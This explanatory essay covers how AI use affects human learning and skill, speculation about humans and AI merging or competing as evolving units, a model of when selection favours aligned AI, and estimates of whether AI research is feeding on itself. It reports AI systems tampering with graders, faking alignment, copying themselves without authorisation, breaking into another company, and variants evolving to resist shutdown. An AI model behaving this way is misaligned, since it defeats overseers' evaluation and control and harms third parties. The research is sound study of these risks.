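An experiment can show that people do better work with AI without showing that they have learned anything. To measure learning, researchers have to test them again without AI.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The experiment covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils practised without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a version that gave hints instead of complete answers, and then took an exam without AI.

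| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | about the same |

The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did better while they had it and worse once it was gone. Hints removed nearly all the harm, but even a huge improvement in practice scores did not lead to better exam results. Pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, as Knowledge at Wharton reports, so they had little reason to change how they used it. The exams came soon after practice, so the study can't show what happens over several years. The chatbots used GPT-4, which made many more mistakes than current models. A more accurate chatbot would produce better practice scores, but copying from it would still teach very little.

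Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster and averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others. People who asked the assistant for explanations, or checked that they understood its code, did better than those who just let it write the program.

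Two other papers from 2026 report similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports that people also give up sooner when working on their own after using AI. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, as further evidence that students use AI to skip the effort that leads to learning.

Experienced workers who use AI may lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer, at four centres in Poland. Before the centres introduced AI to highlight suspicious areas, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. After some months of using AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere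 from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The patients before and after were different, and the doctors were doing more examinations in the later period, so a healthier group of patients or tiredness could account for some of the fall. It is still worrying because each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 of these examinations, so if the effect is real, long experience didn't protect them from it.

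AI can also make people more skilled. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer support agents whose AI software suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour with it, and new and less skilled agents gained the most. When the software failed, agents who had used it for longer still worked faster than they had before it arrived. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students in a Harvard physics course learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active class on the same material.

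These results are compatible with the ones from Turkey because the support agents and physics students still did much of the thinking. The agents had to read each suggestion, decide whether to use it and deal with the customer's response, and the physics tutor led students through problems one step at a time. In the two-equation model, the effect of AI on ability (c) can be positive or negative depending on how people use it, even when the underlying AI is the same.

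### Dependence on a proxy

Hochberg predicts that proxies can lead to dependence and degeneration, and cites a 2001 paper by Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally in support. That paper is about *degeneracy*, which sounds similar to degeneration but means that different structures can do the same job. Degeneracy could explain why a trait becomes redundant once a proxy exists, but it doesn't establish that the trait then decays.

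The experiments support his prediction for learned skills, but only for some ways of using AI. Pupils who copied answers ended up less skilled than they would otherwise have been, while Go players improved. In biological evolution, degeneration means that genes for a trait become less common or stop working over many generations. There is no evidence that AI has caused this in any human trait, and there has not been enough time for it to happen.

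A decline in people's own skill doesn't mean that people with AI achieve less. Suppose a person solves a fraction p of some problems, an AI solves a fraction q, and their failures are unrelated. If the person always recognises a correct answer when either of them finds it, together they solve

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

This gives:

| Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | no AI | 60% |
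| 60% | 80% | 92% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 40% | 90% | 94% |

From the first row to the last, the person loses a third of their ability, but the share of problems the person and the AI solve together rises from 60 to 94 per cent. Practice also becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. Ten extra points of human ability add two points to the joint result when the AI solves 80 per cent of the problems, but only one when it solves 90 per cent. Feedback that depends on what people and AI can build together could therefore keep growing while people become less able on their own.

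This depends heavily on people recognising correct answers. If the person in the second row can't judge the AI's answers and accepts all of them, the joint result falls from 92 to 80 per cent. Someone who sometimes rejects correct answers in favour of their own mistakes could do worse than the AI alone. Losing the ability to check answers can therefore matter more than losing the ability to solve problems, and people may learn to check partly by solving problems themselves. Using AI may not improve joint results in practice either. In the Polish clinics, doctors using AI found growths in about 25 per cent of patients, a smaller share than the same centres had found before they had it, although the patients were again different.

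## Could humans and AI become one evolving unit, or rivals?

People who stop practising a skill because an AI supplies it come to depend on the AI, but dependence alone doesn't make them and the AI one evolving unit. Farmers depend on wheat, and modern wheat does badly without farmers, yet people and wheat still reproduce separately. Biologists call it a transition in individuality only when units that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce as one. If that happened to people and AI, natural selection would act on the combination. If AI instead began to reproduce without people, the two could compete.

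### What mitochondria gave up

Mitochondria, which supply our cells with usable energy, descend from free-living bacteria. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, complex cells most likely arose when at least one bacterium joined an archaeon, another kind of single-celled microbe. The ancestors of both could live and reproduce alone.

Mitochondria now reproduce along with the cell, which passes some to each daughter cell when it divides. What helps the cell survive mostly helps them too, because a mitochondrion that kills its cell usually dies with it. They can no longer reproduce alone. Human mitochondria keep only 37 genes, and the nucleus holds nearly all the others they need.

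Even after a billion years or more, the interests of mitochondria and their hosts don't match perfectly. Most plants pass on mitochondria through seeds but not through pollen, and in many species mitochondrial genes have evolved that stop the plant from making pollen. Genes in the nucleus often evolve to restore pollen production. A merged unit therefore still needs ways to limit conflict between its parts.

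### A proposal for humans and AI

Hochberg has applied this idea to AI with Paul Rainey, who studies microbial evolution at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they argue that growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into an integrated unit on which selection acts as a whole, though they present this as speculation.

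Such a merger could happen without runaway feedback, and it wouldn't necessarily produce a more intelligent unit. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a human–AI unit would need to also count as a single mind.

The obvious obstacle to humans and AI becoming one evolving unit is inheritance, since children get their parents' genes but not their parents' software. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) argues that this is easy to overcome by copying algorithms from the parents' AI devices to the devices their children receive. A law or custom could impose this inheritance from outside, without biology having to supply it, which Rainey calls *scaffolding*.

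### Absorbing something the lineage made

Mitochondria came from outside the lineage that absorbed them, whereas people made AI. Rainey examined this difference in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (*Comptes Rendus Biologies*, 2026). He calls a transition *autogenic* if a lineage produces something new and then absorbs it into its own system of reproduction and inheritance.

Most things that lineages produce never lead to such a transition. A duplicated gene stays part of the organism, and tools and language change human evolution without becoming part of what reproduces. Some cancers, by contrast, become independent of the organism that produced them. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells spread from animal to animal and have evolved as separate lineages for many generations.

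Rainey's closest precedent for absorption comes from experiments with microbes. Mutant cells that exploited simple groups of other cells ended up helping those groups reproduce, playing a role like that of eggs and sperm. But the mutants were living cells that could already divide, and none of his precedents is an artefact that became part of an organism.

For an autogenic transition, the lineage must produce the component itself, and parents must reliably pass it on to their offspring. The combinations must then vary, resemble their parents and differ in how many descendants they leave. AI in its present form meets the first condition but not the others:

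- **Origin.** People built AI, so it came from within the human lineage. The builders were a few firms, however, and most parents had no part in it.
- **Transmission.** Families already hand down phones, subscriptions and settings, as Rainey points out, but no rule ensures that children receive an AI derived from their parents'.
- **Variation.** Human–AI pairs differ because people differ and because some systems remember their users. But huge numbers of people use the same few models.
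- **Heredity.** A child's AI would have to resemble the parents' AI more than a stranger's. Suppose nine tenths of what a system had picked up from a parent survived each yearly update. After 25 years, only about 7 per cent would be left.
- **Differential reproduction.** Pairs with certain kinds of AI would have to leave more pairs like themselves. Nobody has shown that the choice of AI affects how many children people have.

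Current AI fits Rainey's description of a system that persists without reproducing. Firms retrain and update it, and it may change which human traits selection favours, but the human–AI combination leaves no offspring. A borderline case would be a society that let people have children only if they were paired with a particular AI. Rainey also considers AI lineages that reproduce on their own and later form partnerships with people, which would more closely resemble the origin of mitochondria.

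Companies might meet the conditions sooner than families. Firms vary and compete, but they don't normally produce offspring. Rainey suggests that a firm could encode its routines, training and decisions in a portable AI, which others could copy to start a new firm elsewhere with new people. If the new firm resembled the old one, competition could favour whichever combinations of firm and AI produced the most successors. This seems more plausible than the family version because a firm can found a branch in months. But employees would still have children independently of the firm, so the firm would become the new individual without its workers merging with anything. Such a firm would be closer to the cultural groups that Waring and Wood describe than to a cell with mitochondria.

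Rainey argues that in every known transition the parts lost some autonomy, and that the lineage that began the process didn't necessarily end up in control. People could become as essential and as subordinate as mitochondria. Hochberg sounds less worried. He told heise, a German technology news site, that such a change would be "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions also led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. However, a stable organisation can still be bad for its members.

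### Breeding AI or letting it loose

The biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry expect humans and AI to come into conflict rather than unite. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026) examines AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their *breeder* scenario, people control reproduction and decide which traits to favour, as they do with cattle. In their *ecosystem* scenario, nobody decides, and the systems that get copied most become the most common.

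They don't think breeding is safe either. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape their control, whereas farmers selected cattle for traits like milk yield, which didn't help them escape. The centre, where Szathmáry works, also summarises a more general argument that any imperfect control over reproduction selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

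Suppose one copy of an AI in a million has a heritable quirk that protects it from shutdown, and people shut down half the other copies in each round. If the surviving copies all multiply equally fast, the protected kind makes up half the population after 20 rounds. If people shut down nine tenths of the others each time, it takes six rounds. Stricter control selects more strongly for escape, although it also leaves fewer copies in which a new quirk could arise.

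Such systems wouldn't have to be smarter than people. The rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence. Evolution could also work much faster in AI than in animals, because AI systems could pass on what they had learned and change their own design. According to the magazine Stuff, the paper also raises the possibility that a language model could predict what it needs to survive, then find and add the code, much as bacteria pick up useful genes from one another. Müller and colleagues therefore consider the point at which AI is complex enough to evolve further complexity a more important milestone than human-level intelligence. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes their passage on this in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*.

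In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close it is. *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* (Human Progress) explains that whether an animal is domesticated or feral depends on who controls its reproduction. By this standard, today's AI is domesticated, since firms decide which models to train, copy and retire.

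AI systems rely on firms to copy them, but that alone doesn't rule out evolution, because viruses evolve while relying on cells to copy them. The stronger part of the objection is that firms choose what to copy for a purpose and can stop, whereas an infected cell can't decide to make a different virus.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that this ability didn't come from evolution. They also argue that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so they can miss rare but catastrophic faults. Citing the precautionary principle, they want governments to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. That principle is a guide to acting when the risk is unknown, not evidence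 that the risk is larger. A system that copies itself in a test is also far from a lineage, which would need copies that keep running and pass on their differences.

### When helping people pays

Dependence on people might keep AI friendly. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would need them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a draft by two finance researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a mathematical model to work out when this would be true.

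Their model follows AI lineages, such as families of models that share a training recipe. In each cycle of training and deployment, every copy in a lineage is either *self-directed*, meaning it uses all its resources to make more copies, or *aligned*, meaning it gives up a fraction c of them to provide a service to people. Alignment here describes only what a system does, whatever its internal goals.

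A service that benefits everybody gives an aligned lineage no advantage, because its competitors also gain from a richer or larger human population. The advantage comes from the help people give after a failure. With probability p in each cycle, a fault in shared software or hardware strikes a whole lineage at once, and people restore some of the copies. They restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. At s = 0.5 they help both kinds equally.

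If people offer no other reward, selection favours this share of aligned behaviour:

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + z)/(2s − 1)

Here z is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The formula applies when s is above 0.5. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a shared failure strikes in one cycle out of 50 (p = 0.02) and alignment uses a tenth of a copy's resources (c = 0.10). If people restore only the copies that help them and the lineage can't restore itself, the first failure wipes out a lineage that never helps anyone. A lineage that always helps survives, but it gives up a tenth of its growth in every ordinary cycle. The best mixture is 20 per cent aligned, which gives up only 2 per cent of ordinary growth and leaves some copies that people will restore.

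The formula gives these aligned shares for other levels of targeting and self-restoration:

| Accuracy of human targeting (s) | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 10% of human help | Self-restoration at 20% of human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours zero alignment in two cases. The first is when targeting is less than about 85.5 per cent accurate, even in lineages that depend entirely on people. The second is when a lineage's own ability to recover reaches about 20 per cent of what people can provide, even if people target perfectly. Selection could therefore stop favouring AI that helps people long before AI could do without them.

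These thresholds assume that copies in the same lineage act independently, so some can help while others don't. But copies of a model share the same weights, so they may well act alike. Lo and Zhao also analyse the case where every copy in a lineage does the same thing in a given cycle. The lineage can then no longer mix helping and not helping, so selection usually favours either full alignment or none. With perfect targeting, the limit on self-restoration in the same example falls from about 20 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

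### How the incentive disappears

A lineage could spend its resources on better ways to restore itself instead of on people. With 95 per cent targeting and c = 0.10, each unit of resources spent on alignment yields nine times the help that people can give one copy. If a unit spent on backups or repair tools yields more recovery than that, selection favours switching entirely to self-restoration, and alignment drops to zero at once.

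Growth alone can have the same effect. Suppose people can provide only a fixed amount of help, and a lineage can restore itself at 2 per cent of the human level. With perfect targeting, selection favours an aligned share of about 18 per cent. If the number of copies then grows tenfold, each gets a tenth of the help, so self-restoration rises from 2 to 20 per cent of the human level and alignment almost disappears. Lo and Zhao call this *dilution*. It eliminates alignment permanently only if AI can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, shared failures keep shrinking the AI population, and alignment can return.

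People might also stop targeting. It takes time and money to find out which systems really help and direct repairs to them, while even people who don't do this can benefit from better-behaved AI. In the model, people inherit the tendency to target. If those who don't target get the same benefits, they have more descendants, and targeting dies out. If those who target get some extra benefit, targeting can survive, but only once enough others do it to make alignment worthwhile for AI.

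This is the least realistic part of the model. Selection on human genes would take centuries, and societies don't rely on volunteers for other public goods. A government can tax everyone to pay for inspectors, just as the villagers in the irrigation example each agreed to spend a day on patrol. The free-rider problem still applies to firms and countries, which might each hope that somebody else will pay for the checks.

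### Enough alignment to survive

Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow and self-directed activity makes it shrink, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. If the effects have no upper limit, people need an aligned share of at least

harm/(benefit + harm)

where benefit and harm are the effects of equal amounts of aligned and self-directed activity. If the two are equally large, at least half of AI activity must be aligned. In the example above, selection never favours more than 20 per cent, so the benefit would have to be more than four times the harm. If it isn't, and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually falls towards zero, although AI keeps providing some useful services.

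The outcome can also depend on luck. If a larger human population can restore more AI, population growth makes alignment more worthwhile, and alignment promotes further growth. The same feedback loop can speed up a decline. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same settings and starting populations but different random failures. In 52 per cent of them, the aligned share rose high enough within ten human generations to secure human growth. When AI couldn't restore itself at all, it couldn't drive people to extinction, because a shrinking human population could repair less AI, so each failure destroyed more of it.

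Lo and Zhao also sampled 400,000 combinations of settings, with no self-restoration, from ranges they considered illustrative. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of them. Nobody knows how often such failures occur or how much harm self-directed AI would do, so this figure is not an estimate of real-world odds.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that people help AI only after failures. When people also rewarded some systems in ordinary cycles, giving them an extra 20 per cent of their normal output, the figure rose from 2.4 to 36.4 per cent. The version with rewards is closer to the present, because customers already pay for useful AI and that money finances more of it. But AI that is useful to customers can still harm everyone else.

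Punishment is less reliable than reward. Suppose inspectors misjudge one system in ten, and real alignment uses 10 per cent of a system's resources, faking it 15 per cent and escaping inspection 20 per cent. Real alignment then wins only if the penalty for self-directed behaviour removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's copies. Self-directed systems do better if the penalty is weaker, and fakers do better if it is stronger, because inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake. If inspectors misjudged only one system in 20, even the harshest penalty would favour real alignment. So in this model accurate inspection can make severe punishment safe, whereas Müller and colleagues want control so complete that no system can escape.

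Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 incident as evidence that AI systems already try to evade evaluation. Much of the activity of about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. This resembles faking and escape in the model, but evading evaluation wasn't a way for the agents to reproduce.

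### What to look for

The possible outcomes would leave different evidence:

| What to observe | Union | Mutual dependence | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI gets copied | Parents pass it on to their children | People copy the systems that help them | AI copies itself against people's wishes |
| Recovery from a shared failure | People and AI recover or fail together | AI needs people to restore it | AI recovers by itself |
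| People without AI | They can't raise the next generation | They can, but with difficulty | They have more resources for themselves |
| What selection favours | The most successful human–AI pairs | Helpful AI and people who support it | AI that takes resources from people |

Today's situation doesn't fit any of these columns well. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, while people can still have and raise children without AI. The dependence is mostly one-sided, as with a domesticated animal. There would be evidence of a move towards union if children's AI resembled their parents' AI more than their neighbours', and the number of children differed among such families. The most useful measurement of mutual dependence would be how much of the recovery from a large failure required human work.

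Signs of rivalry may appear sooner, because AI can go through many cycles in one human generation. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether an AI system can copy itself, keep changes to its memory or code, and vary by rewriting or merging its parts. They would also check what pressures determine which variants survive, and whether the system can reach outside resources such as cloud computers. They want developers to record each system's ancestry, which could help distinguish a single escaped copy, which is a security failure, from copies that keep running, obtain their own computing power and pass changes on to new copies.

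## Is AI development feeding on itself?

AI can take part in a feedback loop without copying itself. Engineers at AI firms use it to write code and run experiments, then use the results to build the next generation of AI. This is a construction loop, so it can run without any change in people's genes or abilities.

The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". But his argument shows only that each machine could design a better one. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can slow down even as the machines keep getting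 better.

### When progress speeds up

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. It doubles when firms need only half as much computing power to train a system to the same standard. In a model that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 for research in the whole economy, A changes by

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

E is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below one, because people researching at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), so progress slows as software improves.

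Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then

(dA/dt)/A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates only if λ/β, the *returns to research*, is above one. An extra 1 per cent of research effort eventually makes software λ/β per cent better, which adds λ/β per cent to research effort, so λ/β is the loop gain in percentage terms. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the same condition.

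Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes six months. The outcome then depends on β:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Tenth doubling takes | 3.2 months | 11.2 months |
| First ten doublings take | 3.7 years | 7 years |
| After that | infinite at 7.5 years | growth keeps slowing |

Software improves a thousandfold in both columns, so even a huge improvement doesn't prove a runaway.

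### What the estimates show

Software (A) grows at a constant rate only if λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of software. When progress is steady, the returns to research (λ/β) therefore equal the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can estimate both growth rates from historical data.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts the ratio of software growth to effort growth above one. If they are right, AI that could do all AI research might produce dramatically better AI within months on the same computers. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*,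 Davidson and Houlden put the chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 per cent. These figures are guesses informed by a model.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also gives central estimates above one for computer vision, language models, and game-playing AI and similar systems, but the ranges are wide and extend below one. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas that cross between fields. For instance, language models depend on a way of connecting layers that came largely from research on images.

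They then tried a measure based on OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled each year. If computing gets two thirds of the weight and staff one third, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, which gives returns of 0.96. This is too close to one to settle the question, since none of the inputs is accurate to within 5 per cent. The measure also leaves out academic research that OpenAI used. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true returns would be higher.

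### Can more researchers replace more computers?

AI researchers would still need computers for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill allow for this by splitting effort into computing power K and labour L:

E = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

If AI multiplies labour but computing (K) stays fixed, only a share 1 − ε of the feedback remains, and acceleration requires (1 − ε) × λ/β to exceed one. Ho and Whitfill set ε at two thirds because about that share of research money goes on computing. The returns, λ/β, would then have to exceed three, and none of their estimates is that high.

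This formula still lets labour make up for missing computers, only inefficiently. A stricter version sets a ceiling. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*. If labour and computing carry equal weight and computing stays fixed, research effort rises by these factors:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
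|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

When the elasticity is below one, runaway progress can't continue indefinitely without more computers, however high the returns to research are. AI could still improve a great deal before progress slows. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a shortage of computing may well not slow the process until its late stages. That is plausible if the middle row is right, since research could speed up about thirtyfold, but it isn't plausible if the bottom row is right.

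Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity, or how easily labour can replace computing, with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could easily replace computing in one of their two models, but hardly at all in the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to get larger as the largest AI systems do.

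The dispute is largely about whether researchers can make discoveries on small systems and apply them to big ones. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and check. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more experiments over time.

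*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses further evidence that computing matters. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that software for *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of training, improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Progress might therefore slow if computing stopped growing. But firms whose computing kept growing had little reason to look for methods that work with a fixed amount, so past progress may understate what they could find if they had to.

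Cunningham and three colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, tested how far AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Human work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found the easy improvements for less, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence, but they fit the view that AI researchers soon run out of easy discoveries.

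### Chips and revenue

All of this assumes fixed computing power, but AI could help increase it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three loops, in which AI improves its own software, chip design, and chip production. A firm can change its software in days and train a new system in months, but a new chip usually takes years to develop and a chip factory takes years to build. A runaway in software could therefore begin and end before better chips arrived.

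Revenue creates another loop, because better AI earns more money, which firms use to buy more computers and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the software loop, so the two together could run away even if neither would alone. The runaway would still be slow, because firms have to raise the money and build the data centres first.

The revenue loop already operates inside AI firms, whose revenue has typically grown about threefold a year. But outside investors pay for most of these firms' spending, so the loop depends on what they expect as well as on what AI earns. If investors lost confidence, the funding could stop while AI was still improving. The loop looks much weaker in the wider economy. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

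### What AI already contributes

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that Claude, the company's AI, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026. Each engineer added about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures show heavy use of Claude, but lines of code are a poor measure of research, because an engineer who can produce code with almost no effort may add a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

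Self-reports are closer to what we want to know, but they aren't reliable. Anthropic's researchers estimated in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when they had taken 19 per cent longer. AI was much weaker then, so the result is better evidence of how people judge their own speed than of what current AI can do.

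Anthropic also compared its models' choices about what to do next in a research project with those of the human researcher. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. AI also does better than people at well-defined problems of making code run faster, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but it often fails at complicated debugging. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI do research by itself and reports weaknesses both in choosing what to study and in doing the work.

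OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Firms don't usually spend scarce computing on something useless, so this suggests that AI had become much more valuable in research. But the figure doesn't measure how much the research produced. If effort grew that fast and software progress didn't speed up to match, the returns to research would be lower than the older estimates.

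Overall measures of AI show that progress has sped up, but not that feedback is the cause. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* combines dozens of tests into a single score. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by 15 or 16 a year afterwards. METR's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. It doubled every seven months until 2024 and about every four months after that.

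A runaway should produce growth that keeps speeding up, but the index moved from one steady rate to another. The change also came before AI agents did much research. Meanwhile, the leading firms were doubling or tripling their staff each year, and the world's stock of AI chips was growing 3.3-fold a year. In the two-equation model, these increases are a large and growing outside push, so the index could have risen quickly with little or no feedback from AI. The time horizon can't show whether there is a runaway in the latest systems, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, where AI is unusually strong.

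### Is the gain above one?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain by multiplying three numbers: how much better software gets when research effort rises, how much effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when software improves. They take the first to be about one, because both software efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that one extra point on the Capabilities Index requires software to be about 15 per cent better. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 15 per cent.

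The best AI's score rose by about 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9 per cent to their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but seems to be getting stronger.

A gain of 9 per cent where 15 is necessary corresponds to a loop gain of about 0.56. With the inputs they use, that is amplification, and in the long run it would a little more than double the growth that more people and more computers produce by themselves. But the result is sensitive to the inputs. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), estimates that software efficiency as a whole improves tenfold a year, not threefold. Using both rates and several figures for productivity, the loop gain comes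 to:

| Productivity gain from AI | Software improves 3-fold a year | Software improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds one, and it relies on a self-report that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Research effort also rises less than engineers' productivity, because much of it consists of experiments that need computers, not engineers. The low figures are therefore more credible as averages.

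An average can hide a recent change, though. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. This is the best reason to think the loop could soon sustain itself, since AI agents have improved most in the past year. Better measurements could confirm it, but firms would need to publish how much they spend on computing for AI researchers and how much faster complete research projects go when the AI improves.

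These estimates are not fully independent. Parker Whitfill worked on three of the studies discussed here, including the one by Cunningham and colleagues, and most of the studies rely on Epoch AI's data.

Even a gain above one might not last. Suppose training a system involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that process ten times as efficient, the computing power needed falls to 55 per cent of the original total, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. A hundredfold improvement raises it only 1.98-fold, and no improvement to that process alone can more than double it. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely. AI could also accelerate in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while improving slowly at work where good data are scarce.

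Forecasts should also distinguish automating AI research from accelerating it. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he knows the research well but also has a stake in it. He could be right even if no runaway follows, because even when AI does all the research, progress keeps slowing if the returns are below one. In a small METR study in 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that a combined measure of software and computing would grow three times as fast by 2029, while experienced forecasters gave 8 per cent.

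### Do coding agents build their own niche?

Baciak and colleagues claim that AI agents are niche constructors, like beavers or earthworms. They give three examples. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changes the codebases it later works in. AI agents made 110 improvements in 12 hours to a project for training small language models. Agents using an open-source system called OpenClaw give robots new skills, which the agents can then use.

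Good evidence supports the first half of this comparison. Agents change code and infrastructure that remain after they finish, and later agents work with the result, so the changed code is both a construction and an inheritance. The next agent can change a project more safely and easily if the previous one added clear notes and automatic tests than if it left tangled code.

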